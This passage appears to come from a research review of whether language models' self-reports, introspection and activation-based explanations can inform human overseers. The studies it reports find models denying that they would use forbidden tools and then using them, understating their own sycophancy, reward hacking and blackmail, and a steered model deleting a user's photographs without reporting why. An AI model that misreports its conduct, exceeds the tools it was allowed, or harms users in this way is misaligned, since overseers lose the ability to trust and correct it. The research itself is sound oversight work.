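Most overseers ask for an explanation because a model did something strange, not because it made a conventional prediction from a list of medical facts. Karvonen and colleagues collected such strange cases, mostly from real conversations, with a small share from transcripts of agents at work. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then ran 5 to 15 experiments in which it edited the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred. In one case, a model asked to convert a program replaced the user's data with a sine wave. In another, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the investigating model changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story was a comedy again.

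These experiments produced claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The researchers counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. Even the false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought each one worth testing. The researchers also trained models to explain their own unexpected behaviour, using the investigations' findings as examples. On new cases, the trained models' explanations helped weaker observers tell the true claims from the false ones. But they misled stronger observers, because they contained confident, specific predictions about the effects of edits, and these predictions were often wrong.

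Mayne and colleagues found much more consistent gains, perhaps because their cases were easier to explain. In a heart disease record, everything that could have caused the model's answer is listed in the prompt, and textbooks cover the important factors, so a model can explain its answer well by explaining the subject. This would also explain why another model's explanation works almost as well. When the cause is a stray phrase or the name of a variable, knowledge of the subject doesn't help, and the model has to know something about itself. Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged access by training two models on the same evidence about one of them. That model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other did. The existing evidence for informative explanations is therefore strongest where an overseer could have worked out much of the explanation alone.

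## Comparing a model's self-description with other models

Overseers also ask models how they would act in situations that haven't arisen yet. A developer about to give an agent access to company systems might ask whether it would ever use a forbidden tool, and the agent will probably say no. Blandfort and Pawar asked twelve model entries to predict this, and also placed them in scenarios where a forbidden tool worked as well as the permitted one and the pressure to use it kept rising. All twelve gave essentially the same flat denial. Three of them (GPT-5.5 with and without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning) never used the forbidden tool in the final test. The other nine used it about 42 per cent of the time on average.

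The denial therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gave a developer no information about the agent. Discovering this required comparing the answers and behaviour of several models.

### How the study scored predictions

Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations cover demographic bias, exam accuracy, giving way to a user's pushback (sycophancy), choosing wrong answers for extra points (reward hacking), misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's booking policy, handing customers over to human staff, and harmful acts such as blackmail. Six of the twelve entries are small or medium-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

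In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 exam subjects. When it answers correctly, a user insists that another option is right, and the researchers record how often the model gives way. They scored predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Llama-3.3-70B's prediction of 0 per cent for every subject, described earlier, scored 0. Its predictions after seeing the exact questions scored 0.20. Using the other models' average rates to predict Llama's scored 0.37, without asking Llama anything.

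The measured rates are uncertain. If a model's true rate is 30 per cent, the rate measured on 20 questions will typically be off by about 10 percentage points, so even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest attainable correlation for each model and evaluation, which they call the noise ceiling, and left out cases where the measurements were too noisy or the behaviour never varied. They also chose the settings for their fifteen prediction methods on one part of the data and wrote down thirteen expected outcomes before scoring the methods on the rest, which they did only once. Nine outcomes matched their expectations, one matched partly and three did not.

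### Asking about AI agents in general

This table shows the main results, averaged over models and evaluations. The last column is the predicted rate minus the measured rate, so a negative figure means the predictions were too low on average.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | −19 |
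| The model about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | −7 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact items | 0.24 | −9 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | 0.28 | −2 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing the exact items | 0.35 | −8 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | −1 |

Showing the test items improved predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. When the items were shown, asking about AI agents in general gave slightly better predictions than asking the model about itself. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95 per cent interval includes an advantage of at most 0.03 for asking the model about itself.

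Other models' descriptions of themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own description did. Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging, because the errors of several models partly cancel out.

The 0.53 in the last row measures how much of the behaviour models share. It isn't a fair target for a self-report, since it requires having tested the other models. On exam accuracy and reward hacking, other models' behaviour reached correlations of 0.83 and 0.89, so there was little about the individual model left to know. The researchers estimate how much there was to know as follows:

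model-specific share = 1 − (correlation with other models' behaviour / noise ceiling)²

About 4 per cent of the reliable variation in exam accuracy was specific to the model, compared with 97 per cent for breaking the airline's policy. A poor self-report about exam accuracy is therefore weak evidence about self-knowledge. The demographic bias result is stronger evidence against self-knowledge, because about three-quarters of the reliable variation was specific to the model, yet self-reports had a correlation of −0.11 with behaviour. Self-reports also failed to predict whether models broke the airline's policy (0.01), but that figure is less dependable because the final test had only seven conditions per model.

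These behaviours were hard to predict by other means too. The researchers wrote new scenarios from the same descriptions and measured how the models behaved in them, as a cautious developer might do instead of asking. The results correlated at only 0.14 with behaviour on the original tests, though the correlation was 0.56 for the blackmail evaluation.

Models predicted their own behavior better when given a record of it, but the improvement came from the information in the record. Models shown their measured rates for some conditions predicted their rates for the rest with a correlation of 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. In a separate check, six models predicted no better from their own records (0.24) than from one another's (0.25).

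### Whose behaviour do the answers fit?

Averaging cannot affect the study's identity-transfer test, which scores one model's predictions against the behaviour of each model in turn. Suppose Llama predicts how often it will give way in each exam subject. If its predictions contain information specific to Llama, they should fit Llama's behaviour better than Gemini's. Across the final test, predictions made after seeing the items correlated at 0.27 with the predictor's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of 0.02. The self-advantage was similar when models answered about AI agents in general.

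In the final test, the self-advantage was −0.11 for tool misuse and 0.03 for exam accuracy, down from 0.21 and 0.17 in the first part of the data. Someone who saw only the earlier figures might have taken them as evidence of real self-knowledge in both areas.

A model's predictions about another model can also reflect its own performance. When the researchers asked models to predict a named competitor's exam accuracy from the exact questions, the answers fitted the predictor's own accuracy (0.28) better than the competitor's (0.21). Presumably, models predict lower accuracy for others on questions that are hard for them too. This result came from the first part of the data and needs repeating, but it could explain why a question about AI in general also produces a small self-advantage.

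Models answer differently when asked about themselves than when asked about a typical AI. In one comparison that changed only the subject of the question, 72 per cent of answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49 per cent of answers about a typical AI. "Would you?" seems to prompt a statement of policy, while the general question prompts an estimate of frequency. The difference between the two answers did not match how the model's behaviour differed from the other models' average, as it should have if it contained self-knowledge.

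The one sign of self-knowledge was that predictions made after seeing the items added a little to what other models' behaviour already showed (a partial correlation of 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.20), mainly for sycophancy and demographic bias. This could also reflect a good reading of the questions that the other models happened not to share. The evidence supports calling these self-reports largely generic, but it doesn't rule out a small self-specific part.

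### The flattering shift

Models consistently gave more favorable estimates when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 points below the rate for agents in general, and 9 points below after seeing the items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they put themselves 7 points above other agents, so a habit of giving low numbers doesn't fully explain the difference. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results and present it as descriptive.

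A model can rate itself below other agents and still be right about itself. On reward hacking, models predicting from a description understated their own rate by only 2 points but overestimated the rate for AI agents in general by 31. The paper recommends asking about AI in general as equally accurate and less biased. That question was less biased on average, but its typical error was no smaller. Ignoring direction, predictions from a description were off by an average of 25 points for the model itself and 27 for AI in general. When models could see the items, the errors were 23 and 24 points.

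More explicit questions sometimes made the models' predictions worse. When the researchers explained that the reward hacking test counted deliberately wrong answers given for points, Gemini's average prediction fell from 75 per cent to zero and DeepSeek's from 44 to 8. They also used a survey technique in which the model reports only how many actions on a list it would take, so that it never has to disclose a particular one. Those answers had no correlation with behaviour.

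*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap between professed and actual priorities. Models showed more concern for others and the environment when asked about their preferences than when they played games with something at stake for themselves.

### Frontier models and the study's limits

Larger models did not give detectably better self-reports. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their correlations were 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. Across all twelve entries, the more capable models tended to describe themselves somewhat better, but with so few entries this could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). When frontier models predicted their own behaviour well, their answers fitted the smaller models' behaviour about equally well.

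The scoring also can't reward a blanket denial that happens to be true. GPT-5.5 never used the forbidden tool in the final test, so its behaviour had no variation to predict and the researchers excluded the model from that comparison. They also note that the evaluations are public, the reasoning settings were low, and models may behave differently if they recognise a test. For the long agentic tasks, even the best-informed predictions were based only on the opening situation. The study also can't fully separate ignorance from deliberate misreporting.

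The study shows that self-reports are generic but not how vague they are, because most of the answers were percentages and the rest were ratings or choices between two options. An answer written as a paragraph might include conditions that a single number can't express, such as "I give in more often on history than on mathematics." No human overseers took part, so the study doesn't show whether people would have believed the answers or acted on them.

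Blandfort and Pawar mostly compared situations within one model, but self-reports also seem to be poor evidence for an overseer choosing between models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour by people and by a model judge. The two sets of ratings agreed fairly well on which models were most guarded (0.63), but the models' own descriptions had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings. Models that described themselves as wordy did not reliably write more words (0.12, with an interval from −0.23 to 0.47). In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), higher self-ratings on several traits generally went with less of the behaviour.

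### Evidence that models know something about themselves

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked models to predict a property of their own response to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would favour wealth, without writing out any reasoning. At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and, for comparison, trained a second model on the first model's behaviour.

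| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be due to one model being more capable. More training data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. Llama also learned how likely its less common answers were, although its training examples contained only the most common ones. In one test of this, its average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points, whereas a model trained on another model's behaviour improved only to 21.3.

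*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ in their training data or built-in tendencies, and that these differences could let a model predict its own behavior better than another model can, even without introspection. Binder and colleagues themselves suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then identifies the property it was asked about. That would be knowledge of its next response, which is much narrower than knowledge of its character. It would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, such as the main character of a story they would write.

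Their sycophancy result is the closest to what an overseer would want to know, and it agrees with Blandfort and Pawar. Llama predicted whether it would give way to pressure with 74.5 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 50 per cent. But GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted whether Llama would give way with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

A second line of evidence comes from models with deliberately altered behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky choices. The models called themselves risk-seeking when asked about their approach to lotteries. Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code, and these models could say that their code was insecure. A general picture of AI assistants can't easily explain these answers, because most assistants don't behave this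 way. In a follow-up, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to give randomly generated weights to the features of its options. The model could then report those weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. This is a strong test because a generic answer wouldn't match random weights.

Researchers had deliberately given these models one strong tendency. Blandfort and Pawar tested tendencies that nobody had built in for the test, and asked for finer distinctions between situations. Even in altered models, the ability to describe their own tendencies is inconsistent, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls it unreliable in models not trained for it.

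### When stated preferences predict behaviour

Models' stated preferences predict some of their behaviour very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) showed five frontier models pairs drawn from 72 entities and asked which they preferred. In separate conversations, the models advised a user on which of two entities to donate to. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83).

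The link weakened when the models had to complete tasks. They answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for a particular entity. Two models did slightly better for the entities they preferred, one showed signs of doing worse for them, and two showed no clear effect. Even in the model with the strongest effect, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. On longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no effect, though they could have missed a small one. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) makes a similar contrast in its title. Rankings fitted to seven models' choices predicted about 94 per cent of their further choices, which shows only that the choices were consistent with one another.

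The high correlations are not surprising, because saying which charity you prefer and advising someone to give to it are nearly the same act. They don't show that the preferences are specific to the model. If all five models favour similar causes, one model's preferences would also predict another's advice. Slama and colleagues did not report how well preferences predict advice across models.

How well a model's self-description matches its behaviour can also depend on whether both are measured in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave eleven models questionnaires about specific behaviours, then tested those behaviours in the same conversation or a new one. For sycophancy, the correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour fell from 0.47 in the same conversation to −0.07 in a new one. For honesty, measured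 by how models adjusted their confidence, it fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. The models described their sycophancy fairly consistently in both settings, but their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation. An overseer who questions and tests a model in one conversation may therefore be measuring how the questions affected its behaviour.

The honesty result is among the better evidence that a self-report can predict later behaviour, but it isn't typical. When Kocielnik and colleagues combined the tasks, only two of the eleven models kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations. The study also had no control to test whether one model's questionnaire predicted another model's behaviour.

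### Training a model on its own record

If models lack self-knowledge, a developer could try to teach them by measuring their behaviour and training them on the results. But the training may also change the behaviour. Suppose a model gives way to pushback on 30 per cent of law questions and learns to report that figure. If the same training lowers the rate to 15 per cent, the model's report will be wrong, even though it matches the original measurement.

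Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on how often they had answered yes to various kinds of question, then measured them again. After the training, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85), so it was partly describing how it used to behave. The paper names Llama as the clearest example of this, but its printed figures for Llama show the opposite (0.74 before and 0.93 after). Training can also make a model look more self-aware by making its behaviour more like that of other models. On the demographic bias test, Llama's self-reports improved by 0.22, but predictions based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.13.

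Self-reports sometimes keep up with changes in a model's behaviour. Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) similarly found that when models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations matched their current behaviour better than the earlier behaviour described in their training examples. A developer can find out whether a model's self-reports have kept up only by measuring the model again after training.

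Blandfort and Pawar used Binder's style of training to raise Llama's accuracy at predicting its own single responses from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour in the evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting a single response and knowing how often one behaves in a certain way seem to be separate abilities.

### Explaining a decision and predicting a tendency

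These results can be consistent with the evidence that explanations help observers predict a model's answers, because the two kinds of study test different things. Mayne and colleagues asked a model about a decision it had just made, with the case in front of it, and tested the explanation on a very similar case. Blandfort and Pawar asked for a rate across many situations. Similarly, a doctor may be able to explain why she ordered a scan for one patient without knowing how often she orders scans for similar patients.

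Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize a mechanism. While a model processes a prompt, its internal state contains information about the response it is about to give, and training can teach the model to report it. No single state contains a rate across hundreds of prompts, so to report one, the model would have to remember a record or simulate many cases and count the results.

The studies also used different kinds of questions. Mayne's team mostly used medical and business records, where the answers hardly affect how good a model looks, while most of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations concern misconduct, which a model can easily deny.

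The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. In Mayne's experiment, explanations from other models worked almost as well as a model's own, so most of the useful content was shared across models there too.

A model might predict its own behaviour better if it were first asked to write out its response to each test item. Blandfort and Pawar propose testing this, which would show whether models can simulate themselves but don't do so unless asked. They have not yet run the experiment.

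## Testing self-reports by altering the model's internal state

Researchers can check a model's prediction about its behaviour by watching what it does, but they can't check a statement such as "I was uncertain about this step" that way, because it concerns an internal state that nobody has measured. They can test such reports by creating the state themselves. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers with access to the model can change these activations while keeping the text the same, then ask the model whether it detects anything. They also ask in sham trials, where they have changed nothing. Because they know what they altered, they can tell a correct report from one that only sounds right.

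### Lindsey's four criteria

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions for counting a report as introspective. Two of them are that the report must be accurate and that it must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is right, but only because training taught it the phrase. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar worry from Morris and Plunkett, that a model may report a state accurately through a parallel structure that merely coincides with it.

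The third condition is internality, which rules out reports that the model could have inferred from its own output. If a model notices that its earlier replies were strange and concludes that someone has manipulated it, any reader of those replies could have concluded the same. Finally, the model must represent that it is in the state, a condition Lindsey calls metacognitive representation. Suppose researchers stimulate the activations for "love" and ask a model what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because that has become the most likely next word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition.

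### Injecting a concept

To represent a concept such as dust as a vector (a list of numbers), Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations and asked whether it detected one, while adding the vector to those activations. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, identified the concept, and reported an injected thought before using the concept word. Without the requirement about order, a model could succeed by inferring the injection from its own reply.

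With the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's production models gave no false alarms in 100 sham trials. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, about the highest that fits those data, a correct report would have a likelihood ratio of nearly 7. Because the model misses most injections, the absence of a report would lower an overseer's estimate of the chance of an injection only from 20 per cent to about 17.

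The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent. But just 2 of the 50 replies gave any sign of the injected concept, so the model's descriptions of its experience were nearly always useless.

Even successful replies contain claims that the experiment can't check. After an injection of "constellations", the model reported Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly". Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments. A second language model judged whether each reply had identified the concept, which is not always clear. With "poetry" injected, for example, the model suggested "language itself, or perhaps poetry" and then discussed the rhythm and texture of words.

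Later experiments separate detecting an injection from naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on large open-source models, which could often report that something was wrong without reliably identifying it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61 per cent of concept injections and gave no false alarms, but named the concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials. Gemma-3-27B detected and named 34.7 per cent, with 3 false alarms in 972 trials. A model's report that something has changed can therefore be good evidence even when it is guessing what changed.

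### Asking where the change was

Injections can also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey found no such effect in Opus 4.1 on unrelated yes-or-no questions, but Hahami and colleagues found one in the models they tested, according to *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026). In a stricter test, the model must identify which part of the text the researchers altered, so a tendency to say yes doesn't help.

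Rubin and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, an open model, nine numbered sentences and altered its activations for one of them. Guessing which one would be right 11 per cent of the time. The model identified the right sentence in 89.6 per cent of trials when they altered activations in the first layer, but in only 37.7 per cent when they made a change of the same relative strength six layers later. Failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model is generally unable to locate such changes.

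Detecting an injection may not require much of a model either. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to find the altered sentence. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. Even with the model's initial random weights, the probe was right 37.2 per cent of the time. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to read, and a model could learn to read it without having access to anything else about its own computation.

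### Sham trials and constant answers

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. It altered the models' activations while they worked on standard exam, coding and reasoning questions, and asked them whether their computation had changed. None of the models distinguished real alterations from sham trials better than chance. The table shows three of the eight models and a version of Qwen that Ferrara trained to report alterations.

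| Model | Reported a change after an alteration | Reported a change in a sham trial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 94 | 0 of 96 |
| GLM-4-9B | 6 of 90 | 4 of 88 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.9% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained to report | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

In a test without sham trials, Mistral would have appeared to detect 95 per cent of the alterations. Yet its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, the same as the empty statement about shortcuts in the invented example earlier. Qwen always answered "no change", which was correct in every sham trial, so it would have looked excellent in a test with mostly sham trials. Because neither model should earn credit for this, Ferrara used the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to score how well the answers separated altered trials from sham ones. Qwen scored exactly 0.5. In a larger experiment with 11,216 pairs of trials, Qwen and Mistral together scored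 0.5007.

Linear probes detected the alterations with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75.0 per cent in Mistral, so the alterations had left a clear trace. The trained version of Qwen also shows that the test could register a correct report.

Qwen always answered "no change", but its stated confidence in that answer averaged 0.858 in sham trials and 0.620 after an alteration. Confidence distinguished the two kinds of trial with an AUC of 0.647. An overseer who recorded only the answer would have missed this evidence. The evidence is modest, however. Qwen showed the largest such effect among the eight models, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. Lower confidence may also be a general effect of disrupted computation, and it does not show what the disruption was.

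These results don't refute Lindsey's, because Ferrara's models were small and the alterations had no meaning a model could name. In Lindsey's experiment too, Opus 4.1 reported only 9 of 100 random vectors, even at high strength.

### A state that changes behaviour

Ferrara's November follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), altered models' internal state using a direction with a known meaning. Other researchers had found this direction in the activations of open models, where it distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant states. Ferrara added it while models answered neutral questions, then asked them whether the change was pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. For comparison, a model without the added direction answered the same question after seeing only the reply given with the direction added, so anything it got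 right would be inferred from the text.

Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials with one of the directions added. Smaller Qwen and Llama models almost never named it either, and no more often than the text alone could explain. Yet the added state affected Qwen2.5-32B's choices. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 per cent of trials with pain added, compared with 16 to 29 per cent with sadness added.

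The label "pain" may not fit perfectly, because with the direction added, one model wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but never mentioned physical pain. An imperfect label can't explain the whole result, though, since the unmodified Qwen2.5-32B said in all 17,640 of its reports that nothing had changed. This failure is more worrying for an overseer than the August one, because asking the model revealed nothing about a state that made it destructive and that a probe could detect almost perfectly.

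### When the question disturbs the state

Some developers ask models to rate their own states with a number, for example in assessments of model welfare. *Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) compared such ratings with the outputs of linear probes in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was "right now". They removed each question afterwards so that it could not affect later turns.

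The researchers read the probes before the question and again as the model began its answer. For comparison, they also read them at the same point after the user's real next message. Relative to that reading, the rating question moved the probes by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply moved them just as far, so the disturbance came from being asked something rather than from being asked about feelings.

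The ratings tracked the model's state after the question more closely than its state before it. Where ratings and probe readings were positively and significantly related, readings taken before the question explained an average of 2.0 per cent of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6 per cent for readings taken afterwards. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe readings fell, so someone using the ratings to follow a model's mood through a conversation would have got the direction wrong.

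The later reading comes from the same computation that produces the rating, so it may partly capture the rating itself. To test for a causal link, Martorell and Bianchi pushed the activations along each probe's direction. This changed the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. The ratings therefore depend to some extent on the model's internal state, but they are not specific to the state being rated. Of the four probes, the one for the rated state was most closely related to the rating in only 9 of the 32 combinations, when random matching would give about 8. A finer comparison did find that ratings were slightly more closely related to the matching probe. The models' ratings of themselves also correlated with their ratings of the user almost as strongly as with their ratings of "the assistant".

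The ratings from 0 to 9 behaved more like a general impression of the conversation than the precise measurements they appear to be. The tests used small models, compressed to save computing power, and only one wording of each question. Larger models might do better, but within the range tested, size didn't make the ratings any more specific to the state in question.

### Looking for internal signs of an accurate report

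Two studies from autumn 2026 examine the process inside the model that produces its self-report. One of them, *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), injected a concept at one of ten places in a text, or nowhere, and asked three models to name the place or answer "none". It scored only the first word of each answer, so the models had no earlier output of their own from which to infer the injection. The models named the right place in 44 to 66 per cent of trials with an injection, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten places. They correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 per cent of trials without an injection. Results varied with the labels given to the places. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly reported an injection in 87 per cent of trials without one.

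The researchers then traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between places in the text. About 32 "gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change, and one or two "router" heads influence which place it names. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values from a trial without an injection, the models often answered "none" even though the router heads still carried the location. When they gave the two groups values from injections at different places, the answer matched the router heads' location in about 38 per cent of trials and the gate heads' location in 3 to 5 per cent.

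This is good evidence that the reports are grounded and internal, but researchers dispute whether it amounts to introspection. Singh and colleagues, whom Zou's team cite, argue that a general anomaly detector could produce such results. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly in one's own activations is introspection, provided that the report meets Lindsey's criteria. They also found that random vectors of the same size did not work, so the models were not simply responding to the size of the disturbance. However, they had kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best, and reporting where someone planted a vector is very different from explaining why an agent acted.

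Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came closer to such an account without injecting anything. They adapted Plunkett and colleagues' random-weights test, which a generic answer can't pass, and trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for invented characters. For example, Gregor Samsa's choice of washing machine depended on weights for features such as noise and price. These weights never appeared in the training. Early on, the model chose well, with choices that implied weights correlating at 0.82 with the true ones, but it described its own weights badly (0.25). With more training, the figure for its choices rose to 0.92 and the figure for its descriptions rose to 0.83.

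The researchers next built 32 pairs of models, each with one model that reported its weights accurately and one that didn't, and measured how much choosing and reporting relied on the same components. The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. In the accurate models, both tasks depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. If a report and a decision draw on the same components, the report is less likely to have been made up separately from the decision.

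The measure is not ready for testing a single model. Scores varied so much within each group that the groups overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues accept that a low score is not strong evidence against a report. They also selected pairs with a large difference in accuracy. Every accurate model came from the later stage of training and every inaccurate one from the earlier stage, so other differences between the stages may have contributed to the difference in scores.

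### Grounded reports and false motives

One of Lindsey's experiments shows that a model's internal state can cause a self-report without making it true. Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the activations for the original sentence. The model now said more often that it had meant the word, and made up an explanation for why it had thought of bread. Injecting the concept after the replacement word did not have this effect.

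The model's answer depended on its earlier internal state, as grounding requires. But its explanation of why it used the word was false, because Lindsey had supplied the word.

Researchers had written the answer themselves, so they could show that this explanation was false. When an agent explains why last night's transfer of customer records failed, nobody has planted the reason, so overseers have no known internal state to compare with the explanation. Even an agent that could detect injected concepts perfectly might be wrong or vague about its reasons.

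## Testing explanations read from a model's activations

Models often fail to report states that researchers have planted in them, so some researchers instead train a second language model to describe the first one's activations. In principle, an overseer could then learn about a state that the first model can't or won't report, such as the one that made Qwen delete photographs. But a language model still writes the descriptions, so they can be as vague or false as a self-report.

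### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the model under study, known as the target. Using one takes four steps:

1. Run the target on some text and record its activations for one or more words, usually from a layer halfway through the model.
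2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question, such as "What is the secret word?", and one placeholder for each recorded activation.
3. As the oracle processes the prompt, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

The addition rescales the recorded activation so that it is as large as the oracle's own:

new activation = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

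Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. This resembles the concept injections described earlier, except that the oracle was trained to interpret the injected activations.

Karvonen and colleagues gave each oracle about a million training examples. Some were questions about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In more than half, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after those whose activations had been recorded.

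One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. The word did not appear in the text, and the oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, before anyone taught that model a secret. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks.

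The oracles were also often wrong. They had no training in expressing uncertainty, so they usually gave an answer even when they had little evidence. Anthropic, which helped develop the method, also warns that an oracle could report a belief that the target model never formed. For example, the target may represent several clues that a user is Irish without representing that conclusion, and the oracle could infer it from the clues.

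### Vague answers and text inversion

In March 2026, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the published oracles on a wider range of safety tasks, mostly with Qwen3-32B as the target. They asked the oracle 77 questions about the target's reasoning on 33 problems in subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. Claude Opus judged 49.4 per cent of the oracle's answers to be vague or generic. Some of the more specific answers matched the theme of the problem but got the object wrong. For example, when the target was working on arranging plates in a circle, the oracle described arranging the letters in BANANA.

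Even a correct answer may reveal little about the target's internal state. Suppose the target mentions modular arithmetic and then hesitates, and the oracle reports that the target is uncertain about it. The oracle may have detected uncertainty, or it may have recovered the nearby words from the activations and guessed the rest. Oracles are likely to be good at recovering nearby words, which researchers call text inversion, because most of their training consists of predicting them. Text inversion gives no new information to an overseer who already has the transcript.

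To control for text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues compared identical words from different situations. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a necessary fact, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that could occur in the reasoning about either version. The oracle received activations for the same words in both cases, but the target had enough information in only one.

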